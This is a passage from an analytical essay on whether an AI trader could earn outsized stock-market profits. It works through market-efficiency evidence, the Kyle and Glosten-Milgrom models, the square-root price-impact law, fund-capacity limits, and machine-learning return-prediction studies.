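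Top-performing funds also rarely stay on top. Of the US stock funds in the top quarter in 2021, only 0.46% stayed there every year through 2025, according to ETF Trends. If the rankings were pure chance, each fund would have a one-in-four chance of making the top quarter in each of the four later years, and about 0.39% would make it in all four.

The managers of these funds are mostly well-paid professionals with good data, so an AI that matched them would earn no alpha. But the figures cover only funds that take money from outside investors, and a firm with a reliable method has good reason to trade its own money and keep the profit.

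### Mispricings that everyone could see

If competition removes mispricings, obvious ones should not last. The best-known counterexample began on 2 March 2000, when the network-equipment company 3Com sold about 5% of Palm, its hand-held computer business, to the public. 3Com planned to give the rest to its own shareholders later that year, at about 1.5 Palm shares for each 3Com share. On the first day of trading, Palm closed at about $95 a share and 3Com at about $82. Each 3Com share came with a claim on about $143 of Palm stock, so 3Com's price implied that everything else it owned was worth about minus $61 a share.

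A trader could in principle have bought one 3Com share, shorted 1.5 Palm shares and waited for the gap to close. But few Palm shares were in circulation, and they were hard and expensive to borrow. Prices were plainly wrong for weeks, yet most traders could not profit from the error, just as Yudkowsky's hedge fund managers could not short houses. A more intelligent trader would have faced the same shortage of shares to borrow.

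The pandemic trades of early 2020 faced no such obstacle. Wei Dai, a LessWrong user, described one of them in real time in *Open & Welcome Thread—February 2020* (2020). Dai had bought put options on the S&P 500 that would pay out if the index was below 3,000 on 17 April. They lost 40% at first because the market kept rising. When they were up 700%, Dai calculated that market prices had implied less than a 1-in-8 chance of things becoming this bad, and called the trade "a final nail in the coffin" of the efficient market hypothesis.

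Even if those odds were right, luck would produce such a gain about one time in eight. Readers had more reason for doubt than Dai did, since they might never have heard of the trade if it had failed. Dai agreed that they should discount the trade for this reason, and listed several pieces of luck: the options had been unusually cheap, Russia had refused to cut oil production with Saudi Arabia, and American authorities had bungled virus testing.

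At their peak, Dai's two positions were up 2,600% and 5,200%. Then the US government and the Federal Reserve provided trillions of dollars of support, and shares recovered much faster than Dai expected. Dai lost about 80% of the paper profits but still gained about ten times the original stake. An economist writing for Econlib thought trades like this should weaken belief in efficient markets, "but only a little bit".

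That seems about right for a single trade, though the trade also shows how an AI might profit from public information. The AI would have had to forecast the epidemic and then the government's response. Dai followed the epidemiology closely but underestimated the response. Even an AI that could forecast both would have trouble proving its skill, because that would take many such episodes and pandemics are rare.

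### Markets that adapt

Andrew Lo's adaptive markets hypothesis fits these cases better than the idea that markets have a fixed level of efficiency. In Lo's account, traders resemble species competing for food. They use rules that worked in the past, lose money when conditions change, and then adapt or leave. A market's efficiency therefore depends on who is trading in it and how recently conditions changed. Opportunities would be most common just after a shock, such as a new virus, when nobody's rules fit the new conditions.

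An AI that reasons better than other traders would have to understand both the companies and those traders. Barucca and Morone illustrate this with a contest that the *Financial Times* ran in 1997. Readers chose a number between 0 and 100, and the winner was whoever came closest to two-thirds of the average. If everyone reasons perfectly and expects the same of others, the answer is 0. Many contestants worked this out and chose 0, but they lost because the average was 18.9 and the winning number was 13. An AI that priced shares as if its rivals were equally rational could make the same mistake.

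### An AI that nobody else has

Free entry holds down profits in the Grossman-Stiglitz model because anyone can pay *c* to learn *θ*. Suppose instead that only one small trader, using an AI, can learn *θ*. The price then reveals nothing about *θ*, and no rival can enter to reduce the trader's gain. Knowing *θ* is worth ln(1 + n) / 2a, which, with the numbers used earlier, is about 35 times the cost of the research after AI has made it cheap.

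Barucca and Morone expect such an advantage to shrink as cheap AI spreads. Prices would approach a point where even AI models can't find profitable strategies, and traders would compete to absorb new information fastest. But they acknowledge that economies might become more complicated faster than AI traders can adapt.

The fund records don't show whether a first mover would do well, because they describe managers who all had access to roughly the same tools. Sharpe's arithmetic also allows a first mover to succeed, since a minority of active investors can beat the market as long as the rest fall short. The sceptics' case is therefore strongest when anyone can rent the AI. If one firm keeps it to itself, their case depends on how soon rivals build their own. The factor of 35 also assumes a trader too small to move the price. An AI trading billions of dollars would move the price by its own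 buying, until the price reflected much of what the AI knew.

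## The case that trading uses up the opportunity it exploits

Even an AI with no rivals would have to buy its shares from someone, and its buying would raise the price. The commenter who wrote of "exhaustible gradients" in reply to *Potential Bottlenecks to Taking Over The World* gave the example of a drug company whose shares trade at $10, but which an AI has worked out will be worth $20 each when the trial results come out. Only so many shares are for sale between those prices, and once the AI has bought them, buying more would bring no profit.

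Suppose, using invented numbers, that one million shares are on offer, spread evenly between the two prices. An AI that buys them all pays $15 a share on average and makes $5 million when the results come out. It can't make more than that from the forecast, however much money it has. A trader with $1,000 would buy only the cheapest shares and roughly double that money, while a fund with $15 billion would gain 0.03%. The commenter thought this was why successful hedge funds are "victims of their own success".

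In practice, the AI would probably do worse, because sellers who noticed steady buying would raise their prices, even if they didn't know who was buying.

### Why prices respond to anonymous buyers

Glosten and Milgrom (1985), in *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market*, worked out how a market maker should set prices when some customers know more than others and nobody can tell which ones. They assumed that the market maker has no costs and that competition drives the expected profit on every trade to zero. Even then, there is a gap between the bid and the ask, because the market maker has to allow for what each order suggests about the share:

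ask = expected value of the share, given that the next customer buys

bid = expected value of the share, given that the next customer sells

In a simple example, a share is worth either $11 or $9, with equal chances. One customer in ten knows which, and the other nine buy or sell at random. If the share is worth $11, the informed tenth and half of everyone else buy, so 55% of customers are buyers. If it is worth $9, only 45% are buyers. So when a buyer arrives, the chance that the share is worth $11 rises from 50% to 55%, and the market maker breaks even by charging $10.10. By the same reasoning, the bid is $9.90.

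After that sale, the market maker starts from 55% instead of 50%, and the next ask is $10.20. The fifth buyer in a row pays $10.46. If one AI made all five purchases, it has pushed the price almost halfway to $11. The price rises even if nobody identifies the AI, because the market maker only needs to know that buyers are more common when a share is worth more.

Glosten and Milgrom call the informed customers insiders, but say they may just be people who are good at processing public information. That describes the AI the optimists have in mind. The spread widens as more customers are informed. If three customers in ten were informed, the ask would be $10.30 and the bid $9.70.

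The market can close altogether. If the uninformed customers in this example refuse to pay more than $10.25, an ask of $10.30 drives them away. The remaining buyers are informed and buy only when the share is worth $11, so the market maker would lose money on any sale below $11. Glosten and Milgrom point out that a closed market stays closed until the informed traders leave or their information comes out some other way, because there are no trades to reveal it.

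This complicates the forum prediction that an AI could keep winning until everyone else was afraid to trade, because an AI earns nothing from its forecasts in a market with no trading. However, Glosten and Milgrom also suggest that a market maker with some monopoly power could keep a market open by losing money on some trades and recovering it on others. An AI that had become the dominant market maker, roughly as the commenter expected, might be able to do this.

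### How much one informed trader should buy

Glosten and Milgrom's customers trade one unit at a time, so their model can't be used to work out how large an order the AI should place. Kyle's *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (1985) lets the informed trader choose the order size. A share has a true value *v*, which is normally distributed around the current price *p₀* with standard deviation *σ_v*. The informed trader knows *v* and orders *x* shares. Uninformed traders, whom Kyle calls noise traders, together order *u* shares for reasons unrelated to *v*, where *u* has mean zero and standard deviation *σ_u*. The market maker sees only the total, *y* = *x* + *u*, and fills all of it at a single price equal to the expected value of *v* given *y*.

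If the price rises by *λ* dollars for each share in the total order, so that *p* = *p₀* + *λy*, then the informed trader's expected profit is

(v − p₀ − λx) × x

which is largest when

x = (v − p₀) / 2λ

An order of that size raises the expected price by *λx*, which is half the gap between *p₀* and *v*. In the forum's example, the AI would stop when it expected a price of $15. It could buy more shares at a profit, but all its shares trade at one price, so a bigger order would raise the price of every share it buys.

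The market maker knows that the informed trader behaves this way and sets *λ* accordingly. The best estimate of *v* from *y* has a slope equal to their covariance divided by the variance of *y*:

λ = (σ_v² / 2λ) / (σ_v² / 4λ² + σ_u²)

Solving for *λ* gives

λ = σ_v / 2σ_u

The profit for a particular value of *v* is (*v* − *p₀*)² / 4*λ*. Averaged over all the values that *v* could take, it is

expected profit = σ_v² / 4λ = σ_v σ_u / 2

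Suppose the standard deviation of the drug company's value is $5 per share and that of uninformed orders is 100,000 shares. Then *λ* is $2.50 per 100,000 shares. An AI that knows the share is worth $20 orders 200,000 shares, expects to pay $15 for each, and expects to make $1 million. News that good is unusual, and the AI's average profit over all possible trial results would be $250,000.

If uninformed trading doubles, *λ* halves. The AI then orders 400,000 shares, moves the price as far as before, and makes $2 million. Kyle describes this noise trading as camouflage because it stops the market maker from recognising the AI's order. All the profit comes from the noise traders, since the market maker breaks even. If nobody else traded the share, the market maker would know that every order came from the AI, and the AI would earn nothing however much it knew.

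After this single round of trading, the variance of *v* given the price is *σ_v*²/2, so the price now reflects half of the AI's private information, measured as variance. Kyle also considers an informed trader that can spread its orders over many rounds. This trader reveals its information gradually, and as trading becomes continuous, the price reflects all of it by the end. The commenter likewise predicted that the AI would drive the $10 share to $20 in the long run.

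Kyle assumes that only one trader is informed. Rivals with the same information would reduce that trader's profit. He also assumes that the market maker knows how well informed the trader tends to be. An AI that had recently become much better at forecasting could earn more than the formula predicts until market makers noticed the improvement.

### The square-root law

According to *Liquidity Premium and Investment Horizons* (2026), Kyle's *λ* is the standard measure of price impact per unit of order flow. In his model, an order four times as large moves the price four times as far. In real markets, it moves the price about twice as far. Researchers call this the square-root law:

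impact = Y × σ × √(Q / V)

Here *Q* is the size of the order, *V* is the share's total daily trading volume, *σ* is its daily volatility, and *Y* is a constant, usually close to 1. If a share has a daily volatility of 2% and *Y* is 1, buying 1% of a day's volume moves the price by 0.2%, and buying 4% moves it by 0.4%.

The square-root law applies to orders that traders have already split into pieces. Maitrier, Loeper and colleagues (2025), in *The "double" square-root law*, studied the 100 most heavily traded stocks and funds on the Tokyo Stock Exchange and found that the best offer typically holds only about one ten-thousandth of a day's volume. Anyone who wants to buy 1% of the day's volume therefore has to do it in pieces, usually about ten, and traders wait a couple of minutes between pieces to avoid attracting attention. Unless the order makes up too much of the trading, its average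 impact hardly depends on the number of pieces or how long the trader takes. An AI could still do badly by placing its whole order at once, as in the small order book described earlier, but trading slowly would not by itself bring its cost much below the square-root level.

The best evidence comes from records that identify each account. In *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, Sato and Kanazawa (2024) used data on every account's trades in every liquid Tokyo stock from 2012 to 2019. For each stock, they estimated the power of *Q* that best fitted the price movements, where 0.5 is a square root and 1 is Kyle's straight line. The 2,299 estimates averaged 0.489, with a standard deviation of 0.071. They then simulated prices that followed an exact square root and got the same average and nearly the same scatter, so small samples can explain most of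 the variation.

Sato and Kanazawa repeated the exercise for 1,293 active traders, who must have had very different strategies and abilities, and found an average power of 0.493. An AI is therefore unlikely to avoid the law just by trading more skilfully, although a skilful trader might achieve a lower *Y*.

Other markets give similar results. *The Cost of Misspecifying Price Impact* (Hey, Bouchaud and colleagues, 2023) estimated a power of 0.48 from about 190,000 futures orders placed by the trading firm Capital Fund Management. *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (Vasaikar, 2026) found that a square root fitted 178 days of trading in Apple shares much better than a straight line did. The Apple study is weaker evidence because it covers one company and its data did not identify traders, so Vasaikar had to guess which trades belonged to the same order.

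Researchers have not agreed on why the law holds. One explanation is that few people want to sell at the current price, but more would sell as it rises. If the number of shares for sale at each price grows in proportion to the distance from the starting price, a buyer who moves the price twice as far gets four times as many shares. Maitrier and colleagues report that the square-root pattern appears at volumes about 300 times smaller than the usual version of this theory predicts. *Order Splitting and Liquidity Replenishment Are Jointly Necessary for the Square-Root Law* (2026) reports what happened when features of a market were removed one at a time. The pattern largely disappeared only when traders could not split their orders or when new offers did not replace those that traders had accepted.

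Researchers also disagree about whether information plays any part in impact. Maitrier and colleagues shuffled the traders' identities, so that each artificial "order" combined trades by unrelated people, and found the same law. They conclude that impact is essentially mechanical. That conclusion seems too strong to draw from the shuffling alone, because in Kyle's model, too, the market maker can't tell who sent an order and responds to all orders in the same way.

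If an order moves the price because it carries information, the price should stay at its new level, but a mechanical effect should wear off. In Tokyo, the impact of each trade faded in inverse proportion to the square root of the time elapsed. An AI that trades slowly enough could benefit from some of this fading.

### The best size for one order

The square-root law makes it possible to work out how much an AI should buy. Suppose it has an edge of 0.5% in a share. The share's daily volatility is 2%, investors trade $1 billion of it a day, and *Y* is 1. The AI buys in pieces as the price rises, so the early pieces cost less than the late ones. For a square root, the average extra cost works out at two thirds of the final impact:

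profit = Q × [edge − (2/3) × Y × σ × √(Q / V)]

The AI should keep buying until the next dollar would earn nothing, which happens when its own impact has raised the price by the full edge:

Q = V × (edge / (Y × σ))² = $1 billion × (0.5 / 2)² = $62.5 million

| Amount bought | Average cost of impact | Profit | Profit as a share of the amount bought |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $100,000 | 0.01% | $487 | 0.49% |
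| $1 million | 0.04% | $4,578 | 0.46% |
| $10 million | 0.13% | $36,667 | 0.37% |
| $62.5 million | 0.33% | $104,167 | 0.17% |
| $140.6 million | 0.50% | $0 | 0% |
| $200 million | 0.60% | −$192,570 | −0.10% |

At the best trade size, the forecast is worth $312,500 before costs, and price impact takes two thirds of that, or $208,333. An AI with $62.5 million and an AI with $10 billion would both make about $104,000, because $62.5 million is the opportunity's capacity, the amount beyond which more money adds no profit.

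An AI that kept buying would eventually lose money even if its forecast was correct. Doubling the order doubles the gross gain but multiplies the total cost of impact by about 2.8, because that cost grows with the order size to the power 3/2. *Optimal Trading with Linear and (small) Non-Linear Costs* (2015) warns that too much trading can turn a strategy into "a money-losing machine". Hey and colleagues found that underestimating impact is worse than overestimating it. A trader who overestimates the cost of large orders buys too little and misses some profit, but one who underestimates it can turn a profit into a loss. An AI would therefore need to be good at predicting both prices and its own effect on them.

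Putting the best order back into the profit formula gives

best profit = V × edge³ / (3 × Y² × σ²)

Profit rises with the cube of the edge, so doubling the edge to 1% multiplies the profit by eight, to about $833,000. The AI earns twice as much per dollar and can invest four times as many dollars. This gives the optimists some support, because it means better forecasts are worth much more than extra capital. But the most profitable order would then be $250 million, a quarter of the day's trading. Most orders that researchers have measured are below 10%, so the formula doesn't deserve much trust at that size.

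The result is also sensitive to *Y*. Sato and Kanazawa found an average *Y* of 0.842 for Tokyo stocks. Using that value would raise the best order to $88 million and the profit to $147,000.

The calculation covers one purchase and assumes that selling costs nothing and that the purchase's effect on the price does not fade. If selling moves the price as much as buying does, the most profitable order falls to $15.6 million and its profit falls to about $26,000, a quarter of the earlier figure.

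Fading impact helps the AI because each purchase raises the price of later ones by less. Hey and colleagues calculated that when the forecast will take a long time to come true, the trader should hold the impact at two thirds of the edge for most of the buying, then use up the rest in a final burst. Their futures data were best fitted by impact that fades over about a fifth of a day. If that held for the share in the example, an AI that spread its buying over a whole day could buy about 3.2 times as much and make about $336,000. It would still lose two thirds of its gross gain to impact, compared with half under a straight-line law such as Kyle's.

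When forecasts go stale quickly, a trader has less time to spread out its purchases. Hey and colleagues show that it should then buy faster and accept a larger impact on the price, so an AI that specialised in predicting the next few minutes would have higher trading costs per dollar invested.

### What 2% a day would do to the market

An AI that started with $1 million and gained 2% every trading day would have $147 million after a year, $21.6 billion after two years, and about $3.2 trillion after three. The World Federation of Exchanges' *FY 2025 Market Highlights* puts the value of the world's listed shares at $152 trillion at the end of 2025. The AI's wealth would equal about a fiftieth of that after three years and exceed all of it about nine months later.

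It would run out of people to trade with before then. Investors worldwide traded $204 trillion of shares in 2025, or about $0.8 trillion per trading day. The commenter's AI was a day trader, so on the last day of the third year it would have to buy about four times as many shares as the whole world trades in a day, and sell them the same day.

The square-root law gives a rough idea of when growth would slow down. Suppose, very generously, that the AI has a separate edge of 0.5% in every listed share in the world, every day, that every share has a volatility of 2%, and that selling costs nothing. If it placed the most profitable order in each share, it would account for 6.25% of all trading and make about $84 million a day, or $21 billion a year. Since $84 million is 2% of $4.2 billion, an AI that began with $1 million and could keep growing by 2% a day would reach $4.2 billion in about 20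 months, and after that its daily gain in dollars would stop growing.

An edge twice as large would raise this ceiling eightfold, if the formula still held. At 2% a day, the AI would reach the higher ceiling five months later. Compound growth is so fast that even large errors in the assumptions change the date by only a few months.

A profit of $21 billion a year is still substantial. It would cost the world's other shareholders about 1.4 basis points of their wealth each year, so they would be unlikely to notice or to stop trading. At this scale, the AI's own price impact limits its profit long before other investors run out of money to lose. The weak point in the estimate is the assumed edge of 0.5% in every share every day, which would require share prices to be much more predictable than most researchers think.

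An AI could also trade futures and options, but the commenter who raised the limit said it would use those up too. According to the exchange federation, investors traded contracts on $126 trillion worth of the S&P 500 in 2025 through a single type of futures contract. However, an index future is useful only to a trader who can forecast the whole market, and it offers one bet a day, compared with thousands across individual companies. Options on single companies face the same limit as shares, because a dealer who sells call options to the AI will usually buy some of the underlying shares as protection, so the AI's buying still reaches the same order book.

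### Moving on to the next opportunity

The optimists reply that once the $10 share reaches $20, the AI can look for another one. At 2% a day, money doubles in 35 trading days, so an AI could reach that rate by finding one $10 share worth $20 every seven weeks and putting all its money into each. This might be possible with $1,000, but an AI with $1 billion would have to find hundreds of such shares at once, because no single drug company could absorb the money.

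Spreading money over more shares reduces the cost of impact. An AI that divided $62.5 million equally among ten shares like the one in the table would make about $247,000, compared with $104,000 from putting it all into one. With enough money to place the most profitable order in all ten, it would make just over $1 million. Studying more companies therefore raises the AI's capacity, provided it finds a real opportunity in each.

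Later finds are likely to be less profitable, though, because a sensible AI would take the largest mispricings first. Profit is proportional to the cube of the edge, so a share with half the edge yields an eighth of the profit. If the AI had to move from edges of 0.5% to edges of 0.1%, it would need 125 of the smaller finds to replace each larger one. The bid-ask spread, which these calculations leave out, could also take a large part of an edge that small.

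The AI would also have to wait for new mispricings. Once a price reflects everything the AI knows about a company, it can't earn another profit there with more computing power until something changes, such as a new trial, a new competitor, or a new mistake by other investors. The commenter with the $10 share added that most prices move by chance, or in patterns no algorithm could find, and that a trading AI needs changes it can predict over a short time. A 20% mispricing that takes six months to disappear is an excellent find for most funds, but earns about 0.14% a day.

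Other traders would respond too. Researchers measured the square-root law in markets where orders come from a mixture of people, many of whom have no special information. If an AI's well-informed orders made up a large part of all trading, Glosten and Milgrom's market makers would lose money at their usual prices and would widen their spreads in every share the AI might be buying. The law might still hold, but with a higher *Y*. If Maitrier and colleagues are right that impact is mechanical, this effect would be smaller. No one has data from a market in which one trader knew so much more than the others.

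### Why a successful fund grows until its investors gain nothing

An AI that reached its capacity would no longer need more money, but investors might still offer it some. Berk and Green (2004), in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets*, studied what happens when a skilled manager accepts all the money that investors want to provide. They assume that the manager's costs rise faster than the size of the fund, partly because larger trades have more impact. Investors don't know how skilled the manager is, but they learn from past returns. They add money as long as they expect to beat an index fund, and withdraw it when they expect to do worse. The fund therefore settles at the size where

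expected return from skill = trading costs per dollar + fee

A hypothetical manager can beat the market by 5 percentage points a year before costs and charges a 1% fee. Costs rise by one percentage point for every $1 billion in the fund. With $1 billion, investors beat the market by 5 − 1 − 1 = 3 points. That attracts more money, and once the fund reaches $4 billion, their advantage is 5 − 4 − 1 = 0. The manager is as skilled as before and now collects $40 million a year in fees.

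The manager can do better by actively trading only part of the money. The gain after trading costs peaks at $62.5 million, when $2.5 billion is in the strategy. The manager can put any additional money into an index fund and still charge 1% on it. Investors keep adding money until the fund reaches $6.25 billion, when the fees equal $62.5 million. The manager then receives everything the strategy earns, and the investors do no better than they would have in an index fund.

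In Berk and Green's model, some managers are skilled, but their success does not last because new money takes their funds to capacity. The fact that hardly any funds stay at the top for long, which sceptics take as a sign that past winners were lucky, is therefore also consistent with skill. Because of this limit, the dollars a manager earns are a better measure of skill than the fund's percentage return. But the model predicts that investors will match the index after fees on average, so it can't explain why so many stay in funds that trail it.

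Economists have challenged both the theory and its main assumption. Farnsworth (2025), in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets (Revisited)*, argues that Berk and Green mishandled funds whose investment gains and losses move them away from their best size, and proposes a different model. Reuter and Zitzewitz (2021), in *How Much Does Size Erode Mutual Fund Performance*, tested whether growth hurts returns. Morningstar can give different ratings to funds with almost identical records if one falls just above a cut-off and the other just below, and the higher-rated fund then attracts more money. If size hurts performance, that fund should do worse afterwards. The working-paper version found little evidence that it does.

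That result is some evidence against Berk and Green's argument, but it is less relevant to an AI that trades every day. A mutual fund that holds large companies for years trades only a small part of its portfolio in a typical week, so it can grow a lot before its trades cost it much. An AI that replaced its whole portfolio daily would pay for its impact on prices about 250 times a year.

The owner of such an AI might not want outside investors. Once the owner has enough money to fill the strategy's capacity, more money adds nothing to the profit, so it makes sense to pay out the gains instead of reinvesting them. Renaissance Technologies does much the same by limiting the size of its Medallion fund. An AI run this way would produce a large and fairly steady income, but the gains would stop compounding inside the strategy.

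## How much of stock returns machine learning can predict

The estimate that an AI's trading profit would level off at about $21 billion a year assumed an edge of 0.5% in every share, every day. Nobody has published forecasts close to that good. Researchers usually score forecasts by their out-of-sample R²:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared forecast errors) / (sum of squared errors of a simple benchmark)

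"Out-of-sample" means that each forecast uses only data from before the return it predicts. The benchmark is often the average return up to that date. Perfect forecasts have an R² of 100%, forecasts no better than the benchmark have an R² of 0%, and many forecasts are worse and fall below zero. For a share with a daily volatility of 2%, an edge of 0.5% every day gives an R² of about 6% for daily returns. The best-known models of individual shares have an R² of less than 1% for monthly returns.

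### Why a tiny R² can be worth a lot

Campbell and Thompson (2008), in *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample*, tested whether standard variables could have forecast the S&P 500's monthly returns. One of the better variables, the ratio of companies' average earnings over ten years to their current share prices, had an R² of 0.43%, so it left more than 99.5% of the variation in returns unexplained.

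Campbell and Thompson argue that the right comparison is with *S*², the squared Sharpe ratio of simply holding the market. In their data, which start in 1871, the monthly Sharpe ratio was 0.108, and its square is about 1.2%. An investor who holds more shares when the forecast is high and fewer when it is low can raise the average return above cash by a proportion of about

R² / S² = 0.43 / 1.2 = 36%

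Some of that gain comes from taking more risk, so the Sharpe ratio rises by less. Their formulas imply that

Sharpe ratio with the forecast ≈ √((S² + R²) / (1 − R²))

which takes the annual ratio from 0.37 to 0.44.

The same formula gives a reason to distrust a high R². A monthly R² of 20% would give an annual Sharpe ratio of about 1.8 from one decision a month about the whole market. Campbell and Thompson call regressions with a large R² "too profitable to believe". A given R² also produces a higher annual Sharpe ratio over shorter periods, because the trader can use the forecasts more often. A daily R² of 1% would give a ratio of about 1.6 even in a market that earned nothing on average.

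One way to reach the forum's 2% a day required correctly predicting the direction of unusually volatile shares 70% of the time. If forecasts and returns both follow bell curves, that accuracy corresponds to an R² of about 35% every day.

### Many weak bets

A trader who forecasts individual companies can place thousands of bets where a market timer places one. Suppose the correlation between forecast and outcome is IC, which fund managers call the information coefficient, and the trader sizes each bet in proportion to the forecast. Each bet then has a Sharpe ratio of about IC. The squared ratios of independent bets add up, so *n* bets have a squared ratio of *n* × IC². Taking the square root gives the "fundamental law of active management", which Richard Grinold proposed in 1989:

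IR = IC × √breadth

Here IR, the information ratio, is alpha divided by the volatility of that alpha, and breadth is the number of independent bets a year.

An AI that forecasts the next day's return for 500 stocks on 250 trading days makes 125,000 bets. If its forecasts have a correlation of 0.02 with actual returns, the R² is 0.04% and the AI gets the direction right about 50.6% of the time. Under the fundamental law of active management, its information ratio would still be 0.02 × √125,000 = 7.1, high enough that it would practically never have a losing year.

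That figure is before costs, which could easily exceed the gains. For a share with 2% daily volatility, a correlation of 0.02 gives a typical edge of 0.02 × 2%, or 4 basis points. A round-trip cost of 5 basis points would make that a loss. Even with no spread to pay, the square-root law limits the profit. In a share with $1 billion of daily trading, the most profitable order for a 4-basis-point edge is $400,000, and it makes about $53. All 125,000 bets together would make about $6.7 million a year, so a strategy with a very high ratio can still earn a modest income.

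Real bets aren't independent, either. If every pair of bets had a correlation of 0.0001, the ratio would fall from 7.1 to 1.9, and adding more bets could never raise it above 2. A correlation that small can easily arise when one model makes every forecast, because it repeats its mistakes across days and across shares.

It is also easy to count one opinion many times. Suppose the AI forms a view of each company once a month, and these views have a correlation of 0.02 with the month's returns. It then has 6,000 bets a year and a ratio of 1.5. Counting each monthly bet as 21 daily ones leaves the ratio at 1.5, because the correlation with any single day's returns is only about 0.004.

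### What Gu, Kelly and Xiu found

*Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning* (2020), by Shihao Gu, Bryan Kelly and Dacheng Xiu, is a landmark test of machine learning on individual stocks. The researchers used data on nearly 30,000 American stocks from 1957 to 2016, including each stock's industry and 94 characteristics such as its size and recent returns. They combined the characteristics with eight economic variables to make more than 900 signals. They trained their models on the first 18 years of data, used the next 12 to choose settings, and made forecasts for 1987 to 2016.

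| Model | Monthly R² |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary regression on all the signals | −3.46% |
| Regression on size, book value relative to price, and momentum | 0.16% |
| Random forest | 0.33% |
| Neural network with three hidden layers | 0.40% |

A random forest averages the forecasts of many decision trees, each of which sorts shares by yes-or-no questions. A neural network passes its inputs through layers of adjustable weights. Both can pick up combinations that a regression misses, such as a signal that matters only for small companies. The ordinary regression used the same data and did far worse than a forecast of zero, because it fitted hundreds of chance patterns. Networks with more than three layers did no better than the one in the table.

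The models are scored against a forecast of zero. Using each stock's past average return as the benchmark instead would have added about three points to every score, because that average predicts so poorly. The models mostly relied on the same signals: recent price trends, how easily the stock trades, and how volatile it is.

The researchers then formed portfolios that bought the tenth of shares with the highest forecasts and shorted the tenth with the lowest. The best network had an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.35 before costs when companies were weighted by size and 2.45 when they were weighted equally, so much of the apparent profit came from small companies. Naively applying the fundamental law to 6,000 shares a month would give a ratio of about 17. The actual ratios were much lower because shares move together, part of the R² comes from forecasting their shared movement, and a portfolio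 of extremes makes poor use of the forecasts in between.

Avramov, Cheng and Metzker (2023) later found, in *Machine Learning vs. Economic Restrictions*, that much of the profit came from shares that are difficult to trade. The profit shrank considerably when they left out the smallest companies or those in financial distress, and reasonable trading costs reduced it further. In *Machine Learning and the Implementable Efficient Frontier*, Jensen, Kelly, Malamud and Pedersen found that models that ignore trading costs rely on short-lived signals in small companies' shares and earn poor returns after costs, while a model that accounts for those costs during training does much better.

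The size-weighted portfolio earned about 2.3% a month before trading costs. If it replaced every position monthly and each round trip cost 0.5%, trading costs for the long and short sides together would total about one percentage point a month, and the Sharpe ratio would fall from 1.35 to roughly 0.75, which is still respectable. The best network's R² was higher for the 1,000 largest stocks than for the whole sample, so the forecasts weren't merely an artefact of tiny companies.

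### An AI analyst sent back to 1990

Ed deHaan, Chanseok Lee, Miao Liu and Suzie Noh studied how much a machine could have added to portfolios that professionals were already running. Their "AI analyst" used 170 variables, including Treasury rates, credit ratings and the tone of companies' earnings calls, all from public sources that fund managers could have used at the time (Walsh, *An AI Analyst Made 30 Years of Stock Picks*, 2025). The model was a random forest that the researchers retrained each year on all the data since 1980 (CXO Advisory, *"Hire" an AI Analyst?*, 2025). They tested it on 3,337 diversified American stock funds from 1990 to 2020.

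Every quarter, the AI sorted shares into ten groups by expected performance. Where it could, it swapped a fund's weak holdings for similar shares with better prospects. It sold the worst holdings and put the money into an index fund. It had to keep the fund's risk and number of stocks roughly the same, but it still changed about half of the holdings. At the end of the quarter, the researchers recorded the result, reset the portfolio to what the manager actually held, and started again.

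The managers' own alpha averaged $2.8 million a quarter, and the AI's changes added another $17.1 million. The altered portfolios beat 93% of managers over the lives of their funds. The AI relied mostly on simple variables such as company size and dollar trading volume, much as the earlier models had, but combined them in complicated ways.

Some of the gain came from taking less risk. McKenna reports in *This Stanford professor built a 'Terminator' AI fund manager* that the AI improved most portfolios this way. When the researchers let it choose everything, it put an average of 42% into index funds. This fits the record of active funds, most of which would have done better by moving money from their own picks into the index.

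DeHaan told Walsh that the team had spent a year looking for a mistake. Such care is reasonable, because a tiny error can create an impressive result. According to the investment adviser IFA, other researchers checked a well-known study that used machine learning to pick mutual funds and found that one wrong character in the code had pulled in the following month's returns instead of the current month's. This is look-ahead leakage, in which information from after the decision date reaches the model. Correcting the error cut the annual alpha of the two best methods by about 1.4 percentage points, and the remaining alpha could have been due to chance.

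Even if the code is perfect, the main objection to the AI analyst is that the experiment gave one trader later tools that its rivals lacked. Random forests in their modern form date from 2001, so no manager could have run this model in 1990. The researchers may also have chosen the variables with some hindsight, since by the 2020s decades of published work had shown which ones were useful. And the historical prices could not react to the AI's trades, although the same model would have given thousands of funds much the same advice. DeHaan calls the study a thought experiment and told McKenna that "the game changes" once everybody uses such a tool.

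The researchers interpret the $17.1 million as the cost of processing public information, reasoning that managers would have done the same work if it had cost less. The average fund charged only $3.6 million a quarter in fees, so it could not have paid for that much analysis. This argument is persuasive for 1990 but less so for 2015, when free software could train a random forest and a large fund company could have shared one model among dozens of funds. Some managers probably ignored profitable information for reasons other than cost, such as habit or their clients' expectations.

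In *From Man vs Machine to Man + Machine*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues found that their AI analyst beat most human analysts at forecasting share prices. Its advantage was largest for complex companies that disclose a lot of information. Human analysts remained competitive when forecasts depended on institutional knowledge, for example about a company's intangible assets. The AI's advantage over human analysts shrank over time.

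### Whether very large models help with very little data

Both big studies gave their models decades of data on thousands of companies. Malamud, Kelly and Zhou (2024), in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*, claimed success with far less data. They forecast the return of the American market as a whole, starting from 15 variables such as interest rates, dividends relative to prices, and the previous month's return. They multiplied each variable by a random number, added the results, and took the sine and cosine of the total, which gave two new signals. Repeating this 6,000 times gave 12,000 signals. They fitted a model to the most recent 12 monthly returns, used it to forecast the next month's return, and repeated the process each month.

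With 12,000 coefficients and 12 observations, infinitely many models fit the past perfectly. According to textbooks, such models forecast badly. Malamud and his colleagues, including Kelly of the large quantitative fund manager AQR, proved that, under their assumptions, simple models severely understate how predictable returns are. They also reported that forecasts of the real market improved as the model grew. Traders who build rule-based strategies had long believed that smaller models forecast better, and Bloomberg's *AQR's 'Hard to Believe' Study Spurs Clash Over AI Use for Quants* (2025) described a dispute between Wall Street and leading academics.

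One difficulty is that a bigger model can forecast better without having learned anything. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, consider a model that fits the past exactly, using signals that contain no information about returns. In a standard simplified case, its extra forecasting error is

extra error = σ² / (γ − 1)

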